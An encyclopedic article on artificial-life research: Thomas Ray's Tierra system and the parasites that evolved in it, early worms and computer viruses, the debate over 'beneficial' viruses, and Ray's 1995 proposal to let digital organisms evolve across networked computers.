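# Artificial-life proposals to let evolving digital organisms loose on computer networks

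## Digital organisms and the original Tierra

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself with occasional errors, so a population of them can evolve. The idea belongs to artificial life, a field that formed in the late 1980s around attempts to produce living processes in computers and other artificial media. Most researchers in the field have kept their organisms on one machine, but a few have wanted to give them more room. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (1995), Thomas Ray, an ecologist who had studied tropical rain forests for fifteen years, proposed letting digital organisms evolve freely across thousands of computers on the internet. Later projects have put self-copying or self-funding programs on blockchains and, in 2026, on the open internet. Ray's proposal grew out of his trouble with Tierra, his earlier system, in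 which digital organisms evolved on a single computer.

### Selection without a target

In *Tierra Tutorial*, Ray and Hart (1999) name four conditions for evolution by natural selection: entities that copy themselves, a turnover of generations, inheritance, and variation in what offspring inherit. Self-copying programs meet these conditions once their copying is slightly unreliable and space runs short. Suppose a computer's memory has room for a few hundred such programs, and the processor runs each for a moment in turn. A copying error produces a program that needs 700 steps to copy itself, while its neighbors need 800, so it leaves more copies in the same time. Because memory is full, each new copy replaces an older program, and after enough generations the faster program's descendants occupy most of the space. This happens without anyone scoring the programs or knowing beforehand that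 the shortcut exists.

Plant and animal breeders decide what reproduces by picking the parents. Programmers who use genetic algorithms decide it by writing a "fitness function", which scores each candidate solution in a population so that the software can copy the high scorers. Ray (1997), in *Evolving Complexity*, argued that this method can only vary existing themes. Breeders can turn poor wild corn into high-yield corn, but they could not breed algae into corn. Someone who had only ever seen algae could not imagine corn, and someone with a complete description of corn would still not know which algae to favor along the way. This is a fair account of the limits of breeding, but it gives much less reason to think that unguided selection will overcome them on a computer.

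A programmer who sets no target still influences evolution by writing the rules for sharing memory and processor time, which reward some traits and penalize others. Ray accepted this. He told the journalist Steven Levy for *Artificial life* (1992) that selection at the start of a run favors efficiency in line with "the size bias we set up." He left open how the organisms would come to affect one another. Avida, a system that Tierra inspired at Caltech in 1993, gives extra processor time to programs that perform certain logical operations, according to Adami in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*. Its organisms copy themselves just as Tierra's do, but its designers chose in advance what else to reward. In Tierra, according to Ray (1996) in *Tierra*, the only clearly defined criterion is the ability to replicate.

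All the life that biologists have studied is from Earth. With this "sample size of one," as Ray (1991) called it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, they cannot tell which features any evolving system would show and which are peculiar to this planet. Parasites, for example, might be universal or an accident of life on Earth. Life on other planets, if it exists, is out of reach. Ray therefore wanted to start a second, independent case of evolution inside a computer, which he intended as a real instance of evolution rather than a model of evolution on Earth.

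Ray hoped to see open-ended evolution there, meaning evolution that keeps producing new kinds of organism or new complexity. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* repeats a definition from 1999 in which new forms keep appearing "rather than grinding to a halt" at some optimal or stable position. Ray's model was the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new many-celled animals that he dated to about 600 million years ago, after some three billion years in which life had stayed microscopic. He would write the first organism by hand and see whether diversity followed, without trying to reproduce the origin of life. He was willing to call a system living if it copied itself and was capable of open-ended evolution.

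### How Tierra works

Ray had the idea around 1980, as a graduate student at Harvard, when a Go player from MIT's artificial-intelligence laboratory mentioned that a program could copy itself. In *How I created life in a virtual universe*, Ray (1993) recalls thinking at once that copying plus mutation would give evolution. He knew nothing about programming and did not pursue the idea for a decade. In October 1989 he took his plan to the artificial-life researchers at Los Alamos and the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. Most of them doubted it. They said that ordinary machine code, the elementary instructions that a processor executes, is brittle, so random changes almost always break it. One member of the group, Steen Rasmussen, had already tried something similar, but Adami recounts that his programs overwrote their neighbors while copying themselves, and the populations quickly died.

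Ray created Tierra (Spanish for Earth) to address both problems. It is a virtual machine, a computer imitated in software, and programs written for it can run only where that software runs. Ray chose this arrangement partly for safety and partly because it let him design a machine language that would tolerate mutation.

The organisms live in the soup, a block of memory that held 60,000 instructions in most of the early runs. Each organism occupies a stretch of the soup and has a simulated processor, with a few registers for holding numbers and a pointer to the next instruction to execute. Only that organism may write to its stretch, but others may read and execute the code there. Ray compared this arrangement to a semi-permeable cell membrane. It prevented the mutual destruction that had ended Rasmussen's populations, and it made possible the parasites that appeared later.

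Processor time plays the part that sunlight plays for living things. A routine that Ray called the slicer goes round a circular queue and lets each organism execute a small number of instructions. An organism of *n* instructions that takes *c* steps to copy each one needs roughly *c* × *n* steps to produce a daughter. Ray could make the slice proportional to *n*ᵖ, where he set the exponent *p* before the run. The number of turns an organism needs per daughter is then proportional to *c* × *n*¹⁻ᵖ. If every organism gets the same slice (*p* = 0), short organisms reproduce sooner because they have less to copy. With *p* = 1, length cancels out and only *c* matters. With *p* above 1, long organisms have the advantage.

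A second queue, the reaper, determines the order in which organisms die. Newborns enter at the bottom, and once the soup is about 80 percent full, the reaper kills from the top. The oldest usually die first, but an organism moves up a place when it executes an instruction wrongly and can move down when it succeeds at either of two difficult instructions. Faulty programs therefore tend to die young, while capable ones last somewhat longer. The reaper frees a dead organism's memory but leaves its code in the soup until something else overwrites it.

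Tierra introduces errors in three ways. It flips bits anywhere in the soup at a low background rate, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed, which Ray likened to the effect of cosmic rays. It also flips bits during copying, at a rate of about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so an organism of 80 instructions produces on average one altered daughter in every 12 to 31. Finally, it sometimes executes an instruction incorrectly without changing the code, so that an instruction that should add one to a number occasionally adds two, or nothing.

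Programs were still brittle, because in most machine languages a jump instruction contains the numeric address of its destination, and nearly any change to that number sends the program somewhere useless. Including numbers in instructions also makes the language much larger. Ray calculated that the language of Core Wars, a game in which programs fight for a computer's memory, has ten basic operations but about 10¹¹ distinct instructions once the numbers are counted. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, a number he chose to be close in scale to the 64 codons and 20 amino acids of the genetic code, and it has no numeric addresses. A jump in Tierra is instead followed by a short pattern, or template, built from two instructions that stand for 0 and 1 and do nothing else. If the template is 0001, the system searches outward through the soup for the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern, and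 execution continues from there. If the search fails, the jump has no effect and the program continues. Ray borrowed the idea from molecular biology, where a protein finds its partner by complementary shape and needs no coordinates.

Ray seeded each run with the ancestor, an organism he wrote to test the machine and that could only copy itself. It was 80 instructions long, including 48 that made up templates. It searched for the template 1111, which marked its beginning, and the template 1110, which marked its end, then subtracted one address from the other to get its length and allocated a block of memory of that size. Next, it called its copying procedure, which copied the code into that block one instruction at a time. A final instruction released the daughter as a separate organism with its own processor. The ancestor took 839 steps to produce its first daughter and 813 for each later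 one.

### The run of January 1990

Ray first ran Tierra properly on the night of January 3, 1990, on a Toshiba laptop in his bedroom. The machine executed about 12 million Tierran instructions an hour. A single ancestor needs about 400,000 instructions to fill the soup with some 375 organisms, so the reaper would have started killing organisms after roughly two minutes. Ray thought it would take him years to get any evolution from the system.

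Levy describes a bar chart that tracked the number of organisms of each length. The 80-instruction bar dominated at first. Mutants of 79 instructions then appeared and overtook it, and shorter ones followed, as expected in a run whose settings favored small size. Then the 45-instruction bar began to grow. Ray believed that an organism needed a little over 60 instructions to copy itself, so one with 45 should not have been able to reproduce.

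The 45-instruction organisms were parasites, and Ray later traced how a single altered bit could produce one. The ancestor's copying procedure begins with the template 1100. Flipping the third bit changes this to 1110, the template that marks the end of the organism. A mutant with this change mistakes the false marker for its own end, calculates its length as 45, and produces daughters that lack the copying procedure. Such a daughter cannot reproduce alone in the soup. But when it calls for a copying procedure, the search extends 200 to 400 instructions past its own boundary, and if an ordinary organism lies within that distance, the parasite executes that organism's code to copy itself. This does not harm the host directly, but the host must now compete with an organism that has little more than half as much code to copy.

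Parasites cannot take over completely, because they need hosts nearby. When hosts grow scarce, the parasites' calls fail, and the failures push them up the reaper's queue until they die. The hosts then recover and the cycle starts again, as it does with predators and prey. The pattern persisted when Ray switched mutation off and grew the ancestor and the 45-instruction parasite together in a fresh soup, where the two coexisted indefinitely.

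Hosts resistant to parasites evolved next. In one test, Ray placed a parasite between two organisms of a particular 79-instruction type, and the parasites reproduced a little and then disappeared. In freely evolving runs, hosts of that length dominated for long periods while parasites kept arising and failing to spread. Some of these populations later fell to new parasites 51 instructions long. Ray tested fifteen variants of that length against the resistant host, and only one could persist alongside it. His 1991 paper does not explain how it overcame the defense. Levy writes that resistant hosts stopped leaving their location where a parasite could use it, so parasites lost track of their own position and size, and that the newer parasites had regained the ability to examine themselves. He also writes that immunity made hosts longer, which fits poorly with a resistant host one instruction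 shorter than the ancestor. The sequence of host, parasite, resistant host and new parasite is better supported than Levy's explanation of it.

In some runs, hosts evolved code that took over a parasite's processor and used it to copy the host, which drove the parasites extinct. The hosts' nearly uniform descendants included 61-instruction organisms that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Then 27-instruction "cheaters" got between them and captured control as it passed from one to the next. Ray also found that turning off mutation did not always stop evolution, because the parasites' faulty copying shuffled pieces of code between organisms.

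Ray had programmed none of these relationships, although his rules made them possible. Parasitism, for example, depends on his decision to let organisms execute one another's code. Each run differed in detail, but parasites usually emerged within the first few million instructions. Parasites also affected how many other types survived. Ray seeded a soup with twenty self-sufficient types of different lengths, without mutation, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest survived. When he repeated the trial with one type of parasite added, sixteen types remained, including the parasite.

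### The standstill

Ray had described his first communities as showing open-ended evolution, and had concluded that it was "rather easy to create life." Some years later, in *Evolution of Complexity*, he wrote that after a long and rich period Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis." By then he also thought that, with some exceptions, the individual organisms had not become more complex. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* concludes that Tierra's creatures do not satisfy Ray's own definition of life.

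In *Complex Structures* (1995), Ray reports eight runs in which every organism received the same share of processor time. He used a different version of the machine language, with an ancestor of 82 instructions that needed 688 processor cycles to copy itself. The organisms shrank drastically within about 400 generations. Their lengths settled between 23 and 43 instructions, and continuing the runs produced no further significant change. One organism of 43 instructions had evolved a technique that programmers call loop unrolling. It repeated the working part of its copying code three times, so it spent less effort checking whether it had finished. It needed only 3.3 cycles for each instruction it copied, compared with 8.4 for the ancestor and about 4 for a simpler organism of 24 instructions. But the simpler organism had so much less to copy that it finished in 95 cycles, compared with 143,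 so it reproduced faster when processor time was shared equally.

Ray argued in his 1995 proposal that, on a single machine, a program of twenty to sixty bytes that copies itself quickly cannot lose to a much more complex one, which takes far longer to replicate because of its size. An organism in the soup gains nothing by doing anything other than copying itself quickly. Standish (2006), in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, calls the disadvantage that more complex organisms face "parsimony pressure."

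Ray had tried removing the penalty on length by making time slices proportional to size in his longest runs, which lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions. Organisms of 80-odd instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then gave way within one or two million to organisms of 400 to 800. After that, long quiet periods alternated with chaotic ones. Two such communities died out soon after the dominant length rose again, to between 700 and 1,400. Ray suspected the mutation rate, which he had left unchanged while the genomes grew tenfold. His suspicion is reasonable because, at 1,000 instructions, the usual rate of copying errors puts an average of 0.4 to 1 error into every daughter. In another run, with settings that favored large organisms, genomes passed 23,000 instructions. Tierra could therefore produce long genomes, but length is not the same as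 complexity, and Guttenberg and Goldenfeld (2007), in *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics*, note that even with the corrected slices the growth came in bursts with longer and longer pauses between them.

The physicists Guttenberg and Goldenfeld argue that complexity will keep rising only if a system does not favor organisms of any particular complexity and an organism can gain something by being more complex than its competitors. Equal time slices violate the first condition. Proportional slices correct much of that problem but don't address the second condition. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) points to another part of the design, the write protection that keeps organisms from damaging one another. This protection makes them robust but leaves them relatively isolated and restricts how they can interact. If that is right,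 write protection may have helped to limit Tierra, although it also let Tierra succeed where Rasmussen's soup had failed.

Ray thought Tierra's environment was holding evolution back. The soup was uniform and processor time arrived with perfect regularity, so an organism had nothing to find out and nowhere better to go. His favorite example partly contradicts this explanation. He observed that tropical rain forest can grow on clean white sand, and that its hundreds of thousands of species are adapted mostly to each other. Evidently, a plain environment need not limit evolution once organisms are complex enough to pose problems for one another. Ray thought Tierra's organisms had never reached that point and needed a push from outside. He was sure that more memory alone would not provide it. A network of computers might, because a machine has plenty of processor time to spare while its owner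 sleeps and little while he works. An organism that could sense the difference and move would at last benefit from the extra code this required.

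## Worms, viruses and the choice of a virtual machine, 1982–1995

When Ray began to plan Tierra in 1989, programmers had been letting self-copying programs run on networks for well over a decade. Some of these programs were useful, and one had recently clogged thousands of computers, but they did not evolve. Ray wanted to add evolution, and the group he visited at Los Alamos helped persuade him not to do so in the ordinary code of a real machine.

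### Worms at Xerox and on the internet

In the early 1970s B. Thomas, of the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper, a demonstration program that moved between computers on the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet. R. Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes also copied itself, and a program called Reaper searched the network for copies of Creeper and shut them down. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe these programs as background to their own experiments at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, California.

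A local network at the center connected more than 100 Alto computers. Many of these did nothing at night except test their own memory, and Shoch and Hupp wanted a program that could put them to work together. They called it a worm, after the "tapeworm" programs in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. A worm consisted of segments, each running on a different computer, and the segments regularly exchanged status reports. If one stopped reporting, another queried machines on the network until an idle one replied, then copied the worm's program onto it.

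The arrangement depended on users' trust. No worm could interrupt an Alto that was running something else, and users could reclaim a machine by restarting it. Shoch and Hupp also left the software for operating a disk out of every worm, so that they could assure users that their files were safe. One worm put a cartoon on screens around the building each morning. Another was an alarm clock that telephoned people at the times they had requested and kept copies of its call list on several machines in case one failed. A diagnostic worm used as many as 120 computers to test the network's connections.

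One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines, and in the morning they found dozens of computers crashed. Whenever someone restarted a computer, a surviving segment loaded the worm into it and the computer crashed again. Some of the machines were behind locked doors. The two researchers had vaguely worried about something like this and had prepared a message that ordered every segment to stop. The message stopped the worm, but 100 machines around the building were still down.

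Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines and could no longer start properly. If so, one copying error had made a harmless replicator destructive, but the error was not passed on because a segment that crashes on arrival makes no copies of itself. Worms could also grow too large without any error in the code. If a network fault separated the two segments of a worm, each would start a replacement for the other, and after the repair four machines would be running segments instead of two. Shoch and Hupp added more checks and a "worm watcher," a separate program that could shrink or stop an oversized worm. After this test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

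In November 1988 Robert Morris Jr., a student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet. According to Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, it spread out of control to thousands of machines, clogging them and the networks. The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution*, recalled that it had stopped work on the computers of many major universities and national laboratories. Bontchev, in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, attributes the harm to the number of copies and the resources they used. Morris had not designed the worm to destroy anything. At Xerox, Shoch and Hupp could stop every segment of their worms at once. Xerox's users had also known about the worms and could take their machines back, whereas the owners of the computers that Morris's worm reached had not agreed to run it.

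Viruses were also spreading in these years. A worm runs by itself, whereas a virus is code that copies itself into other programs and runs when they do. Spafford dates the first significant virus for MS-DOS, then the usual operating system of IBM-compatible personal computers, to January 1986. Seven years later he counted several thousand.

### The advice at Los Alamos

Ray followed the news about viruses, and Levy writes that it helped revive the idea Ray had put aside as a student. He first planned to evolve programs written in the machine code of a real personal computer. The computer would stand alone, labeled "containment facility", with metal bars across its disk drive and serial port.

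The bars would have offered little protection against carelessness or sabotage. Someone could still have carried an organism to one of the University of Delaware's shared computers, and from there it might have reached the international networks. Unlike Morris's worm, which stayed as he had written it, Ray's organisms would have kept changing. Levy points out that natural selection would have favored the ones hardest to eradicate, just as spraying with DDT favors resistant insects.

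Levy reports that when Ray visited Farmer and Christopher Langton, the computer scientist who had organized the first artificial-life conference, they proposed a virtual machine instead. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, a principle that goes back to Alan Turing, so Ray could invent one whose language worked nowhere else.

Ray tells the story differently in his 1993 memoir. He does not mention containment, lists Langton and Farmer among those who thought machine code too brittle, and presents the virtual computer as his own answer to that objection. A 2021 profile of him in the magazine Grow by Ginkgo says that the meeting "did not go well." But Farmer was certainly concerned about safety. Within months of the visit, he and Belin wrote that Rasmussen's evolving programs had no way into the computer's operating system, because they could live only in a highly specialized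 environment. They added that "all responsible researchers in artificial life" followed such a protocol. In his first paper on Tierra, Ray also called the danger of evolving viruses and worms the most urgent reason for using a virtual computer. Levy is probably right that safety came up, though he may give Ray's two advisers more of the credit than Ray would.

The safety argument rests on how processors read code. A processor treats patterns of bits as instructions, and the same pattern stands for different instructions in different processor designs. Only the Tierra program can read and carry out a Tierran organism's instructions. If someone copied the organism to another computer, it would only be data. Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger in 1992 that his creatures were no riskier outside the program than a text file in a word processor.

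The comparison is a good one, but text files are not always harmless. Spafford notes that some editing programs run commands hidden in the text they open, so a virus can spread through what looks like data. The harm such a file can do depends on what the program reading it can do. Tierra is also safe by this measure, at least on a single machine. Its instructions do arithmetic, move data within the soup, redirect execution and request memory for offspring. None of them opens a file or sends a message, so an organism has no way to do either. This limit is a stronger protection than the unfamiliarity of Tierra's language.

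The virtual computer also changed what happened to mutant programs. On an ordinary processor, an altered program is likely to reach an instruction that makes no sense, and it may then crash the machine. Ray decided that a language that could evolve first required a processor that tolerated such errors. In Tierra, an instruction that cannot succeed only records an error, and execution moves to the next one. The language has 32 instructions, one for each five-bit pattern, so flipping any bit of an instruction produces another legal instruction. Most of these changes still do harm. Ray replied to the skeptics that the same is true of DNA, where mutations are almost always harmful or without effect, and that evolution needs only a very small share of improvements. He had already written a self-copying program for a real computer, and he translated it into the new language to make the ancestor.

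In his 1991 paper, Ray gives another reason for using a virtual computer: it can move to new hardware, while organisms built for a particular processor would become obsolete along with it. He then remarks that the brittleness of ordinary machine code might make the other reasons "moot." This concession is important because, if real machine code could not evolve, organisms that escaped from his original experiment would have been ordinary viruses. They would have become something worse only if the experiment had worked. With the virtual computer, organisms could evolve well and still be unable to run anywhere else.

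### Whether computer viruses are alive

In the same paper Ray wrote that existing viruses and worms could replicate but "fortunately" could not evolve, and that they would probably never be fully alive. Others in artificial life took the possibility that they could be alive more seriously, and newspapers were starting to cover it. In August 1994 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that computer viruses were a form of life, as *Hawking says computer virus is form of life* (Watts, 1994) reported.

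Farmer and Belin had set out the most careful version of that view. They began from the premise that life is a pattern that does not depend on any particular material. A person's cells, for example, are replaced many times over a lifetime, and the person remains. Farmer and Belin added that living things tend to reproduce, store a description of themselves, take in energy, respond to their surroundings, have parts that depend on one another, withstand small disturbances and belong to lineages that evolve. They considered no single property decisive and treated life as a matter of degree, because biological viruses have no metabolism of their own and mules cannot reproduce.

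Computer viruses have most of these properties. They copy themselves, carry their own description, use the computer's energy as a biological virus uses a cell's, and stop working if someone deletes part of their code. Farmer and Belin doubted only that viruses could withstand random changes and evolve, since a random change almost always destroyed a virus and programmers wrote most of the new versions.

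They expected this to change. Computers were becoming more numerous, complex and connected, and they thought someone would probably eventually create a virus that could evolve far beyond its original form. They expected some kind of artificial life within fifty to a hundred years whether or not scientists studied it, because there was money to be made from it. They argued that people therefore had to influence its form early. They feared self-reproducing weapons most, because a later treaty might not be able to eliminate such weapons. The expected arrival of artificial life is a reasonable argument for studying it but not for releasing it, and they did not suggest otherwise.

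Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, went through their list and rejected the conclusion. He had first raised the question in *Computer Viruses* (1991), which appeared in the same volume as Ray's paper on Tierra, and he returned to it in 1994. He accepted that viruses store their own description and interact with their surroundings. On reproduction, he objected that the computer does the copying, just as a photocopier's blueprints do not reproduce themselves when someone builds the machine and uses it to copy them. On metabolism, he pointed out that a computer uses the same energy whether it is running a virus, a game or nothing. A virus, unlike an animal, can also be taken apart and put back together in working order.

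These objections are less decisive than they look. A biological virus also relies on its host to copy it, and Farmer and Belin had deliberately included such borderline cases. The objection about blueprints would apply equally to Tierra's organisms, which reproduce only because a processor executes them, yet they evolve. Whether either kind of program counts as alive depends largely on the definition, as Spafford concedes.

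His claim that no computer virus evolves mattered more, because it bears on how dangerous a virus could become. Some viruses change their appearance from copy to copy, but a person wrote the rules for the change and their function stays the same. He thought that a virus able to evolve would have to be many orders of magnitude larger than most of the programs it infected, perhaps larger than the operating system, and so could run on few computers. Tierra makes this estimate doubtful. Ray's 80-instruction ancestor could evolve because its processor tolerated mutation. The obstacle to evolving viruses in the early 1990s was more likely the brittleness of ordinary computers than the size of the viruses.

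### Useful viruses and their critics

Fred Cohen, who wrote an experimental virus for a security seminar in November 1983 and gave the first formal definition of a computer virus, thought that self-copying programs could do valuable work. Most computers are idle most of the time. IT World Canada's *Viruses* describes his vision of mobile programs that would find this unused capacity, copy themselves into it, work on very large problems in parallel and outlast the machines they ran on. The Xerox worms had already shown a small version of this on one company's network.

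Cohen also wanted such programs to evolve. *Viruses Are Good for You* (Dibbell 1995), a *Wired* report on people who wrote or bred self-copying programs, describes Cohen's experiment with a set of programs that maintained a network. Some deleted unwanted files, using search methods that mutated at random, and those that wasted the least computing power survived. Cohen had proved that viruses can in principle carry out any computation, and summed up the result as "anything a Turing machine can compute, a virus can evolve." The proof gives no reason to expect that evolution will find a particular useful program in a reasonable time, or that a virus would be the best way to run it.

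Mark Ludwig, a physicist in Arizona, defended viruses as objects of study. When antivirus software makers refused to share their collections with him, he offered $25 for each virus sent to him. In 1991 he published *The Little Black Book of Viruses*, which included warnings about misuse and the complete code of four viruses he had written to do no damage. Several computer magazines stopped carrying his advertisements. A French court temporarily barred the publisher from distributing the book with its code, but the case eventually failed. Ludwig said that people treated viruses like an invasion from Mars and that their fear was holding back research.

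Ludwig aimed his scientific argument at work like Ray's. He said that researchers who design a world for their organisms build their hopes into its rules. Nobody had designed MS-DOS for digital organisms, so a designer's hopes could not explain any lifelike behavior that appeared there. Dibbell reports that Ludwig later wrote software that let viruses inherit random variations, so that the descendants of copies that escaped detection would also tend to escape it. After experiments with his viruses, he concluded that Darwinian evolution could not by itself have produced life as we know it.

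Ludwig was right that Ray had designed Tierra to make evolution easier. But Tierra was meant to solve the problem of machine code that breaks at almost any change, and that problem also weakens Ludwig's own conclusion. If programs evolve poorly on a computer with such code, the code is the most likely explanation, and we can infer little about chemistry from the result. Human purposes also shaped the viruses, which programmers had written to spread and other programmers were constantly trying to stop. The inherited variation in Ludwig's viruses does weaken Spafford's claim that no virus evolves, although Spafford could answer that the variation changed how a virus looked to a detector but not what it did.

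Spafford also objected to such experiments because a virus runs without the knowledge or consent of the people whose machines it enters, and its author cannot recall it. Even viruses written to be harmless had caused significant damage through bugs and unexpected interactions with other software. He compared experimenting with computer viruses to experimenting with smallpox or anthrax. He also argued that releasing one in the name of research was poor science, because the experiment lacked controls, a strong hypothesis and the consent of its subjects.

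Spafford accepted some research on self-copying code. He proposed that researchers either build computing environments so unlike existing systems that a virus could not function outside them, or study only existing viruses in familiar surroundings. Ray had essentially done the first. Spafford also saw some promise in "liveware," the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby's name for self-copying software that announces its presence and asks the user's permission before it acts.

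Vesselin Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, asked members of an electronic forum about viruses why they thought a "beneficial" virus was a bad idea, and sorted their answers into twelve objections. Several were about control. A virus writer cannot test a virus on every machine it may reach, since some of those machines may not exist yet. An ordinary program with a bug can be withdrawn or replaced, but nobody can find and correct every copy of a virus. Harmless viruses would also set off security software, and Bontchev observed that a false alarm wastes about as much of a user's time as a real infection.

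Asking for permission would not always help. In an extreme example, Bontchev imagined a virus interrupting an urgent program on a hospital computer to ask whether it may infect it, when no one is there to answer and a patient's life depends on the program. He also described a real case in which a fairly harmless virus caused trouble. A lawyer with poor eyesight relied on software that enlarged the text on his screen. When his computer caught the virus, the software's maker refused to help him until he had removed it and reinstalled everything.

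Bontchev thought that Cohen and his critics disagreed partly because they meant different things by "virus". Cohen's mathematical definition covers any program that can reproduce, including a copying utility that copies itself, while most people mean a program that enters their computer uninvited. Bontchev's point has some merit, since neither he nor Cohen was defending uninvited software. Cohen (1984) reports in *Experiments with Computer Viruses* that he ran his tests with the knowledge and consent of the system administrators, and Bontchev listed the Xerox worm among his good examples of self-replicating programs.

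They still disagreed about whether anyone needed such programs. One of the twelve objections was that a program that does not replicate could do any job a virus could do, with less risk. *Are There Good Viruses?* records that Cohen offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus and had not paid it. The objection is strong where the aim is to compress files or clean up a network. It is somewhat weaker for the Xerox alarm clock, whose copies protected it against the failure of any one machine. It does not apply to an experiment on evolution such as Ray's, because a population that does not reproduce cannot evolve.

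Some virus writers were also coming to accept the objection about consent. Dibbell describes a young man near New York, known as Hellraiser, who had painted graffiti on subway cars before he started writing viruses. He saw both as ways of making his name known. At first he was willing to destroy people's files. Later he wrote only viruses meant to do little harm, and he eventually stopped because he decided it was wrong to "pollute" other people's systems, whether or not he damaged anything.

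Dibbell was more impressed by the possibilities. He expected evolving programs to fill the networks whatever anyone decided, and he argued that people would do better to cultivate them deliberately, as Ray now wanted to do. Langton told him that "we're just going to have to live with" computer viruses. Even if he was right, the persistence of unwanted programs is not in itself a reason to add others. Whether a deliberate release was justified would depend on what people could learn from it and how well the programmers could control it. Tierra had so far given little cause for worry, since it ran on the computers of people who had chosen to install it and its organisms could not leave.

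## Ray's 1995 proposal for a reserve across the internet

In 1993 Ray took a two-year leave from the University of Delaware and joined ATR, a research institute in Kyoto funded by the Japanese telecommunications industry. There he planned a version of Tierra that would run on many computers at once. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles, in *Narratives of Artificial Life*, writes that he presented the plan at the fourth Artificial Life conference in the summer of 1994, and ATR issued it as a technical report in March 1995. Volunteers would install the software on thousands of machines connected to the internet and let it run on spare processor time. Organisms would be able to send messages, and copies of their own code, from one installation to another. Ray would seed the network and then leave further evolution to natural selection.

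Ray's motives were to learn how evolution produces large increases in complexity and to obtain new software, according to the journalist Gordy Slack in *Revolution in A-Life Evolution* (1994). Ray pointed out that unsupervised natural selection had produced the nervous systems of primates, while programmers could not match the abilities of an insect. But most of the programs that researchers had evolved were shorter than a hundred bytes.

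Ray particularly wanted software for parallel computers, in which many processors work at the same time. Such software is fairly easy to write if every processor carries out the same instruction, but much harder if each runs different code toward a common goal. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology*, Ray (1993) doubted that people would ever manage the harder kind on a large scale. He observed that evolution had already done so in the human body, where trillions of cells share the same genome but brain cells and liver cells use different parts of it. He called a digital organism's parallel processes its cells, and he hoped for organisms with many specialized ones. On Earth, large organisms with many specialized cells had appeared in the Cambrian explosion, so he set out to provoke a digital version of it.

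### The argument for a network

Ray argued that complexity evolves in communities of interacting species, and that such communities need large habitats with partly isolated regions and conditions that differ from place to place and sometimes change. He saw the internet as such a habitat, so he thought digital organisms spread across it might undergo their own Cambrian explosion.

Ray's case for communities rests on species adapting to each other. A faster predator favors faster prey, which favor still faster predators, and Ray thought that such races could drive the evolution of nervous systems. Climate and geology change too slowly to have the same effect. He also drew on Steven Stanley's 1973 theory of the Cambrian explosion. In Stanley's account, as long as every organism made its own food, the best competitors crowded out the rest. The first grazers would have fed mainly on the most common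 algae, which made room for rarer kinds. More kinds of algae then supported more specialized grazers, and carnivores made room for rarer grazers in the same way. Ray's own experiment with twenty types of organism fits this account, since twice as many types survived when he added a parasite.

Ray's favorite evidence, the rain forest that grows on white sand, is weaker than he believed. He called it the most complex ecosystem on Earth, but its plant diversity is low for the region. In *A Floristic Study of the White-Sand Forests of Peru* (2010), Fine, García-Villacorta and colleagues surveyed 16 plots at seven sites and found an average of 41.5 plant species in a tenth of a hectare, which they describe as extremely low. Forests on more fertile soil in the same region have more. They also classified 114 species as living only on white sand, and these and other white-sand specialists made up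 more than 83 percent of the stems they counted, so the soil evidently has a large influence on what grows there. Still, several dozen plant species sharing sand, rain and sunlight support a more modest claim, that a community can be more varied than its physical surroundings.

A harder problem is that interaction between species may be necessary for great complexity but is not sufficient. Ray (1997) wrote in *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase* that evolution can produce great complexity only within an ecological community. The original Tierra was such a community, with hosts, parasites and cheaters, yet Ray acknowledged in *Network Tierra* (1997) that it had yielded "only modest increases in complexity." Interaction can even reward simplicity, as it did when Tierra's first parasites succeeded because they had lost almost half of their ancestor's code.

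The organisms need a large habitat partly because of the memory and processing they require. Ray (1996), in *Advantages of the network environment*, imagined a minimal community of a hundred species, each with 500 individuals of 10,000 bytes. It would occupy about 500 million bytes, while the usual soup held one or two hundred thousand bytes. A single computer could have that much memory, but its processor would have to serve 50,000 organisms in turn. Dividing the memory among many computers gives each part its own processor. According to Slack's *Virtual Evolution*, an article for the magazine California Wild, Ray estimated that a single machine able to provide enough complexity would cost $300 million.

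Ecologists have also found that larger areas hold more species, probably because small areas support small populations, which are more likely to die out by chance. The usual formula is *S* = *KA*ᶻ, where *S* is the number of species, *A* is the area, *K* is a constant and *z* is between 0.1 and 0.3. Ray suggested that memory might work like area for digital organisms. If it did, a reserve with a thousand times as much memory as one computer would hold only two to eight times as many species. The formula also does not predict that any of them would be more complex. Ray agreed that size alone would probably not be enough.

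This is why Ray also wanted variety and disturbance. Hundreds of tree species share a tropical forest, even though in theory, when two species live in the same way, the better competitor eventually eliminates the other. One leading explanation is that storms and other disturbances keep interrupting the competition before any species wins. On a network, owners who switched off their machines would cause disturbances, and slow connections would keep some populations partly separate.

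In *Auto-catalytic evolution*, Ray (1996) expected the network to supply only the push that Tierra's organisms had lacked, and then expected the organisms to create further problems for each other. He could not estimate how strong the push had to be, and nothing in Tierra's history showed that the process would continue once begun.

The internet has a kind of spatial variety that a single computer lacks. Ray argued that distance inside a computer is the time needed to move data between two locations. In a computer's main memory this time is the same for every pair of locations, because all data passes through the processor, so no place is near or far. Other researchers had tried to enrich Tierra by arranging its organisms on a two-dimensional grid, which Ray considered an artificial copy of physical space. On a network, data takes longer to travel between some machines than others, and the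 supply of processor time also varies.

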